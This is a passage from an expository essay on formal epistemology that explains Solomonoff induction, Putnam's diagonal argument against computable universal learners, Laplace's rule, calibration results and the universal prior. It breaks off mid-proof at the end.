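# Ideal theories of inductive reasoning and the limits of computation

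## What do an ideal reasoner and a computable reasoner look like?

Inductive reasoning uses what someone has observed to draw conclusions about what they haven't, such as predicting tomorrow's sunrise from past ones or estimating a feature of a population from a sample. Formal epistemology, which uses mathematics to study belief and evidence, often approaches induction by defining a perfect reasoner, one who starts with suitable probabilities and revises them by an exact rule as data arrive. Such a definition can be precise even if no algorithm could do what it describes. A reasoner is *ideal* if a mathematical rule fixes its opinions, whether or not an algorithm could carry out the rule, and *computable* if an algorithm can work out its opinions. What use is a theory of the ideal reasoner to people and machines, who have to calculate?

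The question took shape in the 1950s and 1960s. Rudolf Carnap tried to build an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam objected in 1963 that no method can both follow an algorithm and eventually detect every pattern that an algorithm can generate. Ray Solomonoff published several models of prediction in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave them a rigorous footing around 1970. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the resulting theory as an attempt to avoid the conflict Putnam described. Mark Gold studied procedures that may change their answer a finite number of times before they settle (1965), and then learners whose task is identification (1967). In identification, the learner watches a growing stream of data and must eventually settle on a correct description of the whole stream, such as the code number of a program that generates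 it. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, compares this with the simpler task of extrapolation, in which the learner only has to become good at predicting the next item.

### Predicting one bit at a time

In the standard model, data arrive as an endless sequence of bits, and the reasoner states a probability for each bit before it arrives. Real observations are richer, but Sterkenburg suggests that the model has some claim to be universal, to the extent that one can code other learning problems into it.

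A *prior* is a probability distribution over the possible data sequences, held before any data come in. To specify it, we only need to give the probability p(x) that the data begin with x, for each finite string x. The empty string must have probability 1, and p(x) must equal p(x0) + p(x1), since a sequence that begins with x must continue with 0 or 1. For example, the fair-coin prior gives every n-bit string probability 2⁻ⁿ.

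*Conditionalisation* is the Bayesian rule for learning. Having seen x, the reasoner discards every sequence that does not begin with x and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. The forecast that the next bit is a 1 is then

p(1 | x) = p(x1) / p(x).

A *predictor* is a rule that turns each finite string into a probability for the next bit. Every prior that gives all finite strings positive probability yields a predictor, so the choice of prior determines in advance how the reasoner will respond to any run of data. For example, the fair-coin prior gives a forecast of one half at the start and still gives one half after a thousand 1s in a row, so someone who holds it never learns anything.

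Suppose a reasoner, Ada, considers three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: every bit is a 1; the bits alternate, starting with a 1; or a fair coin produces them. She gives these the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first bit is a 1. This had probability 1 under the first two hypotheses and 0.5 under the third, so she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of a 1 under it: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The products add up to 0.9, which was her probability for a 1 before she saw it. She divides each product by 0.9 to get her new probabilities, then updates those in the same way after each further bit.

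| Data so far | All 1s | Alternating | Fair coin | Forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.955 |
| 111 | 0.952 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.976 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

From the second bit on, each 1 doubles the odds of "all 1s" against the coin. A single 0 then rules out "all 1s", the leading hypothesis. If the data repeat the block 1110 for ever, which is an easy pattern to spot, Ada will keep treating them as coin tosses, because she gave that pattern no probability of its own at the start and conditionalisation cannot raise a probability of zero.

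An ideal reasoner can consider every sequence of bits that a program can generate. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so these sequences can be arranged in a single infinite list. The reasoner gives the first sequence a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Whichever sequence on the list is the true one, it starts with a positive probability, and the data eventually rule out each false rival, so the reasoner's confidence in the correct next bit climbs towards 1. Belot observes that, if we ignore limits on computation, a cruder method also always works, namely predicting with the first sequence on the list that still fits the data. A computable reasoner can't follow either method, because no program can produce the list.

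### Turing machines and the halting problem

An algorithm is a set of instructions that some machine can carry out to complete a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that this definition leaves open what the machine can do. In 1936, Alan Turing specified a deliberately simple machine. In Belot's version, it has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, and a processing unit with finitely many internal states. Each command applies to a particular state and symbol read, and specifies what symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right or stay put, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters a special halting state. If it never does, it gives no answer for that input.

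Turing's thesis is that Turing machines can do anything "purely mechanical", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes from him. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because "purely mechanical" is an informal idea. According to the encyclopedia entry *Modern Logic*, Turing argued that the machines capture what step-by-step working amounts to, that certain changes to their design don't affect what they can compute, and that large classes of numbers are computable. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that the thesis is what lets people read a theorem about Turing machines as an absolute limit on anything that computes.

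The best-known such limit concerns the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. If a program H could always decide this, one could write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if H outputs that it does not halt, and loops if H outputs that it halts. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. According to *Modern Logic*, Turing's original argument concerned whether a machine will go on printing 0s and 1s for ever, which is much the same problem.

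The imagined list faces a closely related obstacle. A sequence is *computable* if some machine, on input k, always outputs its kth bit. To list the computable sequences, one would have to separate the programs that produce an output for every k from those that run forever on some k, and Belot proves that no machine can list exactly the programs that always produce an output. The ideal reasoner with a weight on every computable sequence is therefore mathematically well defined, but nobody can build it in the way just described. Putnam's argument is about whether a cleverer computable method could do as well.

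Real numbers, and therefore priors, need a slightly different definition of computability, because no machine can finish writing out infinitely many digits. A number is computable if a machine, given any k, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of it. A prior is computable if a machine, given any finite string and any k, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of that string's probability. Ada's prior is computable. Belot notes that the prior for a biased coin is computable only if the coin's bias is a computable number. There are only countably many machines, and so only countably many computable numbers, but there are uncountably many possible biases. Almost every possible bias is therefore uncomputable, and so is the prior it yields.

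### Computable, semi-computable, limit-computable

Defenders of an uncomputable ideal usually reply that we can at least approximate it. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of approximation.

A machine can calculate a computable quantity to any precision the user chooses. For example, if a coin lands 1 with probability √2/2, the machine can calculate that probability to six decimal places, or six million, and the user will know when it has reached that precision.

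For a *semi-computable* quantity, an algorithm produces estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value, but there is no computable bound on how far they still have to rise. The most important example here is Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a string x the probability that a universal machine (a Turing machine that can run any other machine's program) will produce output beginning with x when its input bits are random. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) sketch a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ⁿ to a total whenever a program of length n has finished printing x. Nothing is ever subtracted, so the total is always a lower bound on the prior. But a program that has printed nothing in a billion steps may print x at the next one, and no general method can rule that out.

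Estimates of a *limit-computable* quantity eventually converge to its true value but may move away from it along the way. Forecasts from the universal prior behave this way because each is a quotient, p(x1)/p(x), of two quantities whose estimates rise. Suppose the estimates are 3/64 and 8/64, for a forecast of 0.375. If a program of length 6 that has already printed x now prints a 1, the forecast rises to 4/8, or 0.5. If a new program of length 5 then prints x followed by a 0, it adds 2/64 to the denominator only, and the forecast drops to 0.4. Leike and Hutter compare a program that produces such estimates to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the program ran long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They hold that any ideal model must be at least limit-computable, because an answer is useless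 if no ordinary Turing machine can approximate it in practice. "In practice" overstates how usable the approximation is, since its user never learns how good it is.

Any semi-computable probability distribution is also fully computable. The probabilities of all strings of length n add up to 1, so once the rising estimates for them add up to 0.999, each estimate is within 0.001 of its true value. This provides the error bound that semi-computability alone does not guarantee. The universal prior can be semi-computable without being computable only because it is a *semi-measure*, meaning that the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string itself. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so they contribute to the probability of x but not to that of x0 or x1.

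### When two reasoners come to agree

A second reasoner, Ben, accepts Ada's three hypotheses but gives them the probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their probabilities for "all 1s" start 0.4 apart, but after ten 1s in a row Ada's is 0.9996 and Ben's is 0.992. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of convergence happens very generally.

Their theorem needs a condition and a measure of disagreement. A prior p is *absolutely continuous* with respect to q if every event to which q gives probability zero also gets zero from p: whenever q(A) = 0, p(A) = 0. The measure is the total variational distance d(p, q), the largest gap (strictly, the supremum) between p(A) and q(A) over all events A, including events that concern the whole infinite future. Let ω be the infinite data sequence and ωₙ its first n bits. Then, for priors that give every finite string positive probability:

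If p is absolutely continuous with respect to q, then with p-probability 1, d( p(· | ωₙ), q(· | ωₙ) ) → 0 as n → ∞.

In *merging*, a reasoner with prior p is certain that she and a second reasoner will come to agree on everything simultaneously as they learn more of the same data. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) contrasts this with Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's weak merging, which concerns only forecasts one step ahead.

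This certainty is relative to p, and the other reasoner may not share it. Cleo, for example, might split her belief evenly between the coin and a source that alternates, with a one per cent chance of a slip at each bit. If Ada also gives that source a small weight, she leaves room for everything Cleo thinks possible, so Cleo is certain that their forecasts will merge. Ada is not certain, because she gives nearly half her probability to an endless run of 1s, to which Cleo gives zero. On that run, Ada's forecast would climb towards 1 while Cleo's would settle near one half.

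Bayesians rely on convergence because they have little else to say about where a prior should come from. On the view that Sterkenburg traces to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, rationality requires coherent probabilities and conditionalisation but leaves the choice of prior free. Two rational people may then disagree wildly over the same evidence, which looks like a poor account of scientific objectivity. The usual answer is that their opinions will merge as shared evidence outweighs the differences between their priors. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". The qualification in brackets matters because each reasoner can be certain of agreement only if the two already share a view of which events have probability zero, and neither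 coherence nor conditionalisation supplies that. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement may take.

It has a consequence for truth as well as agreement. Sterkenburg applies it to mixtures, which are priors that spread positive weights over a list of hypotheses. If a hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives every event at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property, called *dominance*, implies absolute continuity. So if any hypothesis on the list is the true source of the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. An ideal reasoner who could put every computable prior on the list would converge on any computable source.

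### Three idealisations

An ideal reasoner has several distinct freedoms. One is *unlimited computation*, which lets it hold beliefs that no algorithm can compute. The mixture over all computable priors requires unlimited computation.

*Unlimited time and memory* is a weaker idealization. A reasoner with both must still follow an algorithm, but the algorithm may take any finite number of steps. Such a reasoner could test a formula with a hundred true-or-false variables by writing out all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰ rows.

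*Logical omniscience* means being certain from the outset of every logical truth and of everything that follows from one's beliefs. The usual probability axioms require it, since they give every logical truth probability 1. Suppose one of Ada's hypotheses is that the data are the binary digits of π. To update on the trillionth bit, she needs to know the trillionth digit, but conditionalisation makes no allowance for the work of calculating it or for doubt about the result. A computable reasoner with enough time can achieve part of this omniscience, as the formula with a hundred variables shows, but not all of it. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence in the logic of "all" and "some", whether it is a logical truth.

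A computable reasoner can use any finite amount of time and memory, but it lacks unlimited computation and whatever part of logical omniscience depends on it. This is the weakest limit one can put on a reasoner that has to finish a calculation, since it allows even calculations that would outlast the universe. Negative results about computable reasoners therefore apply more broadly than positive ones. If no computable method can perform a task, then, assuming Turing's thesis, neither can any computer or any human who works by mechanical rules. But a computable method that can perform the task may take too much time or memory for anyone to use.

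The computability requirement applies only to the reasoner. Sterkenburg repeats the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, so far as he knows, is under no such restriction. Assuming that the data come from a computable source is a separate step, which makes the learner's task easier. Putnam grants this assumption and asks whether a computable method can then learn every pattern it might encounter.

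## Can a computable method learn every computable pattern?

Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, a 1963 essay on Carnap's project, he set out to prove that no formula for the strength of evidence can do what a reasonably good human judge might do without one. In a radio talk from the same period, he argued that if one such formula were correct once and for all, a computer that followed it would be the cleverest possible learning machine, and that no such machine can exist.

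Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a method of prediction:

- It learns every computable pattern. That is, if the data follow any computable sequence, the probability that the method gives to the actual next bit approaches 1. Putnam asked only that this probability rise above one half and stay there. He thought that scientists would eventually notice any such pattern, so a formula meant to reconstruct their reasoning should do so too.
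- It is computable. Otherwise nobody could follow it, and it would hardly count as a method.

### Building the diagonal sequence

Take any computable predictor. We can build a sequence that goes against it, one bit at a time:

1. Calculate the predictor's forecast for the first bit. If it gives a 1 less than half the probability, make the first bit a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
2. Give the predictor that bit as data, calculate its forecast for the second bit, and choose the second bit by the same rule.
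3. Continue in this way for ever.

The predictor is computable and so are the other steps, so the resulting *diagonal sequence* is a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. A predictor that meets the second condition therefore fails the first.

A machine can calculate a forecast to any precision, but if the forecast is exactly one half, the machine may never be able to confirm that it is not slightly more or less. Calculating each forecast to within 1/8 and applying the rule to that estimate avoids this problem. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 5/8, which is still too low for it to learn the sequence.

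The predictor's rule fixes the diagonal sequence in advance, just as the definition of π fixes its digits, so no adversary has to watch the predictor and react to it. Another computable predictor can forecast the sequence by running the same steps. So every computable predictor fails on a pattern that another computable predictor gets right from the first bit.

Putnam's original computability condition was weaker than the one above. He asked only that, for any true computable hypothesis, one could calculate how many more confirming observations would raise the next forecast above one half. Even this condition conflicts with learning every computable pattern. A program can calculate how many 1s to add before the method gives another 1 a probability above one half, add them, put a 0 next, and repeat. The method's forecasts for the resulting sequence are wrong infinitely often.

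The same argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive bits, so the first n bits of the diagonal sequence have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, or (5/8)ⁿ with the rounded estimates. Both bounds approach zero as n grows. (If a prior already gives probability zero to some finite string, any computable sequence that begins with that string will do.) No computable prior can therefore dominate all the others, because it would have to give positive probability to every computable sequence, each of which has probability one under some computable prior.

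### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose a reasoner starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. After seeing k ones in n bits, she should give the next 1 a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It is easy to compute, and it works well for coins. Its diagonal sequence, with ties broken towards 0, starts like this:

| Data so far | Forecast that the next bit is 1 | Actual next bit | Probability given to that bit | Probability of the string so far |
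|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1/140 |

Laplace's rule can't learn the alternating sequence 010101…, because it uses the number of 1s so far but not their positions. After an even number of bits, half are 1s, so the rule assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1, and a 0 follows. After an odd number, there is one more 0 than there are 1s, so the rule assigns a probability below 1/2, and a 1 follows. However long the alternation continues, the rule never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. It gives 0101 a probability of 1/30, lower than the 1/16 given by the fair-coin prior.

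An obvious repair is to split the prior evenly between Laplace's rule and certainty that the data will be 010101…. The repaired predictor learns the alternating sequence, but it has a diagonal sequence of its own. It initially gives a 1 probability 1/4, so the new sequence begins with a 1. This refutes the alternating hypothesis, and the predictor follows Laplace's rule from then on. The next bit is a 0, and the original alternating sequence follows, giving 10010101…. Another repair would let the predictor learn this sequence, but it would then fail on a different one.

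A predictor can learn a sequence even if it assigns that sequence probability zero. Laplace's rule gives a run of n ones a probability of 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows, yet the probability it gives to another one approaches 1. Positive probability is enough to guarantee that a predictor will learn a sequence, but it isn't necessary. The diagonal construction proves more than the corollary does because it produces a sequence that the predictor never learns.

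### The mixture of all computable priors

The ideal reasoner can make every repair at once by using a mixture of all the computable priors. If we number these priors μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and call their weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the mixture gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Because it dominates every computable prior, the mixture converges on any computable source, and so it learns every computable sequence.

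Sterkenburg also gives a bound on how much its mistakes can cost. Suppose that a predictor loses −log₂ q points whenever it gives probability q to the bit that then occurs. A forecast of 1/2 costs one point, 1/4 costs two, and complete confidence in the right bit costs nothing. Adding these losses over a string x gives −log₂ p(x), because the forecasts multiply to give the probability of the string. The mixture's *regret* relative to the ith predictor is its total loss minus that predictor's. Since ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x),

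regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

The bound holds for strings of any length. For example, suppose the mixture gives a weight of 1/1024 to the prior that assigns probability 1 to the sequence 010101…. That prior loses no points on that sequence, so the mixture loses at most ten in total. The mixture loses at least one point each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most ten times, whereas Laplace's rule does it at every step of the sequence.

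The bound also requires no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if, as Schervish points out, nature need not share the statistician's computational limits. If nature is not computable, the mixture may fail to predict the data, but any computable rival can beat it by at most a fixed number of points. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction by showing that it succeeds if any method does. The bound's guarantee is slightly weaker, because it limits total losses but does not ensure that the mixture's forecasts converge on every sequence where some rival's do.

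But no algorithm can calculate the mixture. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable priors, and give the ith prior on the list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. A machine could then find ξ(x) to any given precision by adding up terms until the remaining weights were negligible. The mixture would therefore be computable and would have a computable diagonal sequence, which it could not learn. But the prior that gives this sequence probability 1 would be on the list, so the mixture would have to learn it. This contradiction shows that no program can list exactly the computable priors. Solomonoff included this mixture among his 1964 models and noted that it is not computable.

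A mixture over any list that a program can produce is computable, and it learns every sequence that its prior on the list gives positive probability. The mixture's diagonal sequence is never one of these. A computable reasoner can therefore keep extending the range of patterns it learns but can never learn every computable pattern.

### Does a good method have to be universal?

Carnap's first answer was that his published systems did not put individuals in any order, so Putnam's difficulty did not arise for them. As Sterkenburg points out, Carnap also recognised that order matters and planned systems that would take it into account. His second answer was that an inductive logic needs to handle only "laws of finite span", under which what happens at one position depends on a fixed number of positions just before it. Putnam's example was a law under which the prime-numbered positions are red.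 Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law, while Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it.

Laplace's rule is inadequate even by Carnap's standard, because alternation is a law of span one. But Carnap's restriction avoids the diagonal argument, at least for deterministic laws. Under any such law, the data eventually repeat a block forever, and a program can list all such sequences by pairing each possible opening string with each possible block. A mixture over that list is computable and learns all of them. Its diagonal sequence never settles into a repeating block, so Carnap could exclude it along with the primes.

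Many Bayesians would deny that anyone should expect a universal method. Sterkenburg cites Colin Howson's view that every prior contains inductive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and not others. On this view, Putnam's result is another example of a limit that David Hume had already found, and a reasoner should choose a prior for the problem at hand. This seems right, but it gives up Carnap's larger hope of finding a starting point that reason alone could justify.

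Putnam's premise about human scientists is also open to doubt. If human inductive practice is computable, his own argument shows that it too must miss some computable pattern, so it is unfair to fault Carnap's formulas for missing one.

Putnam thought that scientists could learn every computable pattern because they invent theories. He described a method that lists hypotheses in the order people propose them and always predicts with the earliest one that fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, only finitely many others come before it. The data eventually refute every earlier hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction, and the method predicts correctly from then on. Putnam conceded that a method whose predictions depend only on past data would share the defect he found in Carnap's. His own method avoids this defect because its predictions also depend on which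 hypotheses people propose.

Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour examined this suggestion in 1994. As Sterkenburg reports, they asked why Putnam's method should have access to a powerful outside source of hypotheses if Carnap's may not. The source would have to be powerful because no algorithm can produce a stream containing every computable hypothesis. If the scientists' proposals follow from the data by some algorithm, then the scientists and the method together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to the pair. Putnam therefore needs human creativity to be uncomputable, or at least to draw on something other than the data. It is hard to see how anyone could show that it does so and that it covers every pattern.

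Kelly and his colleagues suggested that Putnam could make a more modest claim by treating his method as an *architecture*, a general recipe for building predictors. For every computable pattern, there is a computable predictor built from this recipe that learns it. That is true, and it is consistent with there being no single predictor that learns every pattern. They doubted that this would help Putnam, because he would be endorsing the recipe while calling every predictor made from it inadequate. Sterkenburg adds that the same holds for Bayesian methods, since for any computable pattern a Bayesian can choose a computable prior that gives it positive weight. Putnam's objection therefore applies to all computable methods, and he is wrong to present it as a special defect of Carnap's.

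Jaakko Hintikka drew the opposite lesson in 1965, that if there is an optimal strategy for induction, it can't be computable. Defenders of Solomonoff's universal prior accept this and settle for a weaker kind of computability.

### Forecasters who are certain of their own success

Statisticians found a parallel result about calibration. A weather forecaster is *well calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gives rain a probability of 30 per cent, and likewise for other probabilities. In 1982, Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian's prior gives probability 1 to her being well calibrated. This leaves open whether some prior would make her well calibrated whatever the weather did.

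Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no forecasting method is calibrated in every possible world. He considered a world in which the chance of rain is a fixed function of the forecast and never equals it. For instance, rain might have an 80 per cent chance whenever the forecast is 30 per cent. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then settles on a value different from the forecast. Dawid, commenting on Oakes in the same year, used the diagonal construction to give a version without chance, in which it rains if and only if the forecast probability of rain is below one half.

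Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* shows that this is enough to make a forecaster fail even a weak standard. He calls a forecaster "high-low calibrated" if her forecasts match the outcomes on average, both on days when she gives a 1 a probability of at least one half and on days when she gives it less. Laplace's rule fails this test on 010101…. Its forecasts average close to one half, and half the bits are 1s, so it looks well calibrated overall. But the next bit is 0 whenever the forecast is one half and 1 whenever the forecast is lower.

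Oakes's result applies to every forecaster, so even an ideal one, such as the mixture of all computable priors, has a diagonal sequence on which it fails. A computable predictor's diagonal sequence is itself computable. The mixture learns every computable sequence, so its diagonal sequence must be uncomputable. Whether the mixture's failure matters therefore depends on whether nature could produce uncomputable data.

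Schervish made his remark about nature in a discussion of *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid 1985), which argued that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a suitable calibration test must eventually agree, so that one can treat the agreed values as objective probabilities. In a separate 1985 publication, Schervish proved that there are uncountably many data sequences on which every computable forecaster fails to be high-low calibrated. For such data, no computable forecaster could supply the values Dawid wanted. Dawid replied that these sequences are rare, in the sense that any computable Bayesian gives the whole set of them probability zero.

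Belot answers that these failures are typical in another sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a string of bits, each adding as many as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can keep adding bits that go against the forecasts until the forecaster's record is badly wrong, and can do so again on every later turn. Because this strategy exists, the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a topologically negligible, or "meagre", set. This remains true for all computable forecasters taken together. Bayesians are therefore certain of a success that is rare by a standard topological criterion. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a probability-one event can easily be meagre, and a Bayesian can ask why topology should guide her expectations. But she can't cite her own prior as independent evidence that the failures are unlikely.

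### Exposing an ignorant expert

The diagonal argument can also help someone judge forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a probability for each day's weather, and a client wants to know whether the expert understands the weather. The client writes down a test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the weather that followed. The test must reject a bad expert after finitely many days, and it should rarely reject an expert who knows the true probabilities.

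Earlier work had shown that an ignorant expert can pass any such test with high probability by choosing forecasts at random with suitable probabilities. One simple test counts how often the outcome that the expert called less likely happens. An expert can pass it by choosing at random between forecasts of 25 and 75 per cent, making the low forecast more likely when high ones have done badly so far, and vice versa. Randomising helps because the weather, unlike a diagonal sequence, can't depend on a forecast the expert hasn't drawn yet.

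In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) required the test to be computable, as it would have to be for the parties to write it into a contract. For any small number ε, they constructed a computable test that no computable strategy can reliably pass without knowledge. The test rejects a true expert with probability less than ε, but for each computable strategy there is a computable source of weather on which the test rejects that strategy with probability above 1 − ε.

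The test goes through a list of all programs, numbered from 0. For program m, it looks for a string of weather to which a forecaster using that program would almost always give a very low probability. If that string occurs, the test rejects any expert who gave it a probability below ε/2ᵐ⁺¹. A true expert's forecasts are the real probabilities, so the chance of wrongly rejecting her because of program m is below ε/2ᵐ⁺¹. Over all programs, these chances add up to less than ε.

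This works even though no program can list the computable priors, because the client can wait. A program that runs forever without producing a forecast never yields a string to test, so it does no harm. The client runs each calculation a little longer each day and enforces a rejection once the relevant calculation finishes. A forecaster using the mixture can't wait, because she has to give a probability before the next bit arrives. Hu and Shmaya show that the daily work can be made quick, partly by delaying the verdict, so an ignorant expert might keep the job for a very long time.

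They also found exactly where the protection ends. An expert with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will halt, can pass any computable test that rarely rejects true experts. If the test stopped after a fixed number of days, an ordinary program could find a winning strategy by checking finitely many possibilities. But the test may go on for ever, so the expert's first forecast has to fit a strategy that works for every possible length, and the oracle lets her find one.

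## Does an uncomputable universal prior escape the problem?

No algorithm can calculate the mixture of all computable priors, because no program can list exactly those priors. Solomonoff and Levin instead mixed over a larger collection that a program can list, which includes some members that are not quite probability distributions. A predictor using the resulting universal prior learns every computable pattern, and an algorithm can approximate the prior from below. Whether this answers Putnam's objection depends on what happens when someone uses the prior to make predictions.

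### Programs chosen by coin tosses

The construction uses a *monotone machine*, a Turing machine that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and cannot change an output bit once written. A universal monotone machine can simulate any other monotone machine. If its input begins with the code of some machine, it processes the rest of the input as that machine would. The universal prior M assigns each string x the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when each input bit is chosen by a fair coin toss.

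Call a string of input bits a *minimal program* for x if the machine prints x after reading all of it but not after reading only the first part. The coin produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and one run of tosses can't begin with two different minimal programs for the same x. So the probabilities add up:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x.

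A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine is enough to show how the sum works.

| Input begins with | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1s for ever |
| 10 | 1/4 | 101010… for ever |
| 110 | 1/8 | 11 and then nothing |
| 111 | 1/8 | a copy of the remaining input |

The output begins with 11 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 21/32, where the 1/32 comes from the copying program when the next two input bits are both 1s. It begins with 111 with probability 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64, and with 110 with probability 1/64. After 11, the forecast is therefore 33/42, or about 0.79, for a 1, and 1/42, or about 0.02, for a 0. The remaining 0.19 is the probability that the output comes from the program that prints 11 and then prints nothing more.

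The toy machine favours endless 1s because one input bit is enough to produce them. Similarly, on a universal machine, any sequence with a short program gets a large share of the probability, and programs that copy their input ensure that every finite string gets some.

### A collection that contains its own mixture

Every monotone machine defines a semi-measure in this way, and these are exactly the semi-computable semi-measures. A program can list them all by listing each machine's instructions. It does not have to check whether a machine will keep writing, which was the impossible part of listing the computable priors.

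We can give the ith semi-measure on the list a weight wᵢ and mix them as the ideal reasoner mixed the computable priors. An algorithm can approximate this mixture from below by running more and more machines for longer and longer, so the mixture is a semi-computable semi-measure and appears on the list. It dominates every semi-measure on the list, including every computable prior.

The mixture and the coin-tossing construction yield the same class of priors, given suitable conditions on the machines and weights. Sterkenburg presents this result as a theorem due partly to Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. Random input to a universal machine has some fixed probability of beginning with the code of the ith machine, and the universal machine then behaves as the ith machine would on random input. That probability acts as the weight wᵢ in the mixture.

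Diagonalisation doesn't immediately rule this out, and functions on numbers show why. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions fᵢ that always give an answer. Then g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. The contradiction disappears if we include functions that sometimes give no answer, because g(i) never finishes when fᵢ(i) doesn't, so g can be on the list. Similarly, a program for building a diagonal sequence against M can get stuck, because it needs M's forecasts to a definite precision and cannot determine when it has reached that precision.

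### What dominance guarantees

Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, and M gives every string at least w times the probability that μ gives it. As with the mixture over computable priors, this dominance makes M's forecasts converge to the true ones with μ-probability 1. Solomonoff also proved a bound on the total error. If we take the gap between M's forecast of a 0 and the true probability at each step, square it, and add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total is at most

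½ ln(1/w).

The bound follows from the previous section's limit on regret, which is ln(1/w) for M. At each step, M's expected excess loss is at least twice the squared gap between the two forecasts (a case of Pinsker's inequality), so twice the expected sum of these squared gaps is at most ln(1/w).

The weight w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The bound is about 0.35 × K, plus a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. If we ignore the constant, the total squared error for a source with a 100-bit program is at most about 35. Each forecast that is off by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to that total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 139 in an endless stream of data. For forecasts off by 0.1 or more, it is at most about 3,500.

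These limits apply to averages, but large overruns are unlikely. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, measured the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasts' probabilities. They showed that the total error has an expected value of at most ln(1/w), and that it exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2). For the 100-bit source, the expected total is at most about 69, and the chance that the total exceeds 80 is below one per cent.

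Leike and Hutter call this convergence extremely fast. It is fast if we count errors, but the theorem doesn't limit how late the last one can occur. If a source printed a million 1s and then started to alternate, M's worst forecasts, even if few, would come after the millionth bit. The user also can't calculate the bound for her own case without knowing the source.

### Diagonalisation returns

M meets Putnam's demand that a method learn every computable pattern. It is also semi-computable, which would meet a weakened demand for computability if that demand applied to M itself. But Putnam's conditions apply to a method of prediction, and people predict with the forecasts M(x1)/M(x), which Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 are not semi-computable.

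Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that an algorithm could approximate the forecasts from below. Then a program could build a sequence as follows:

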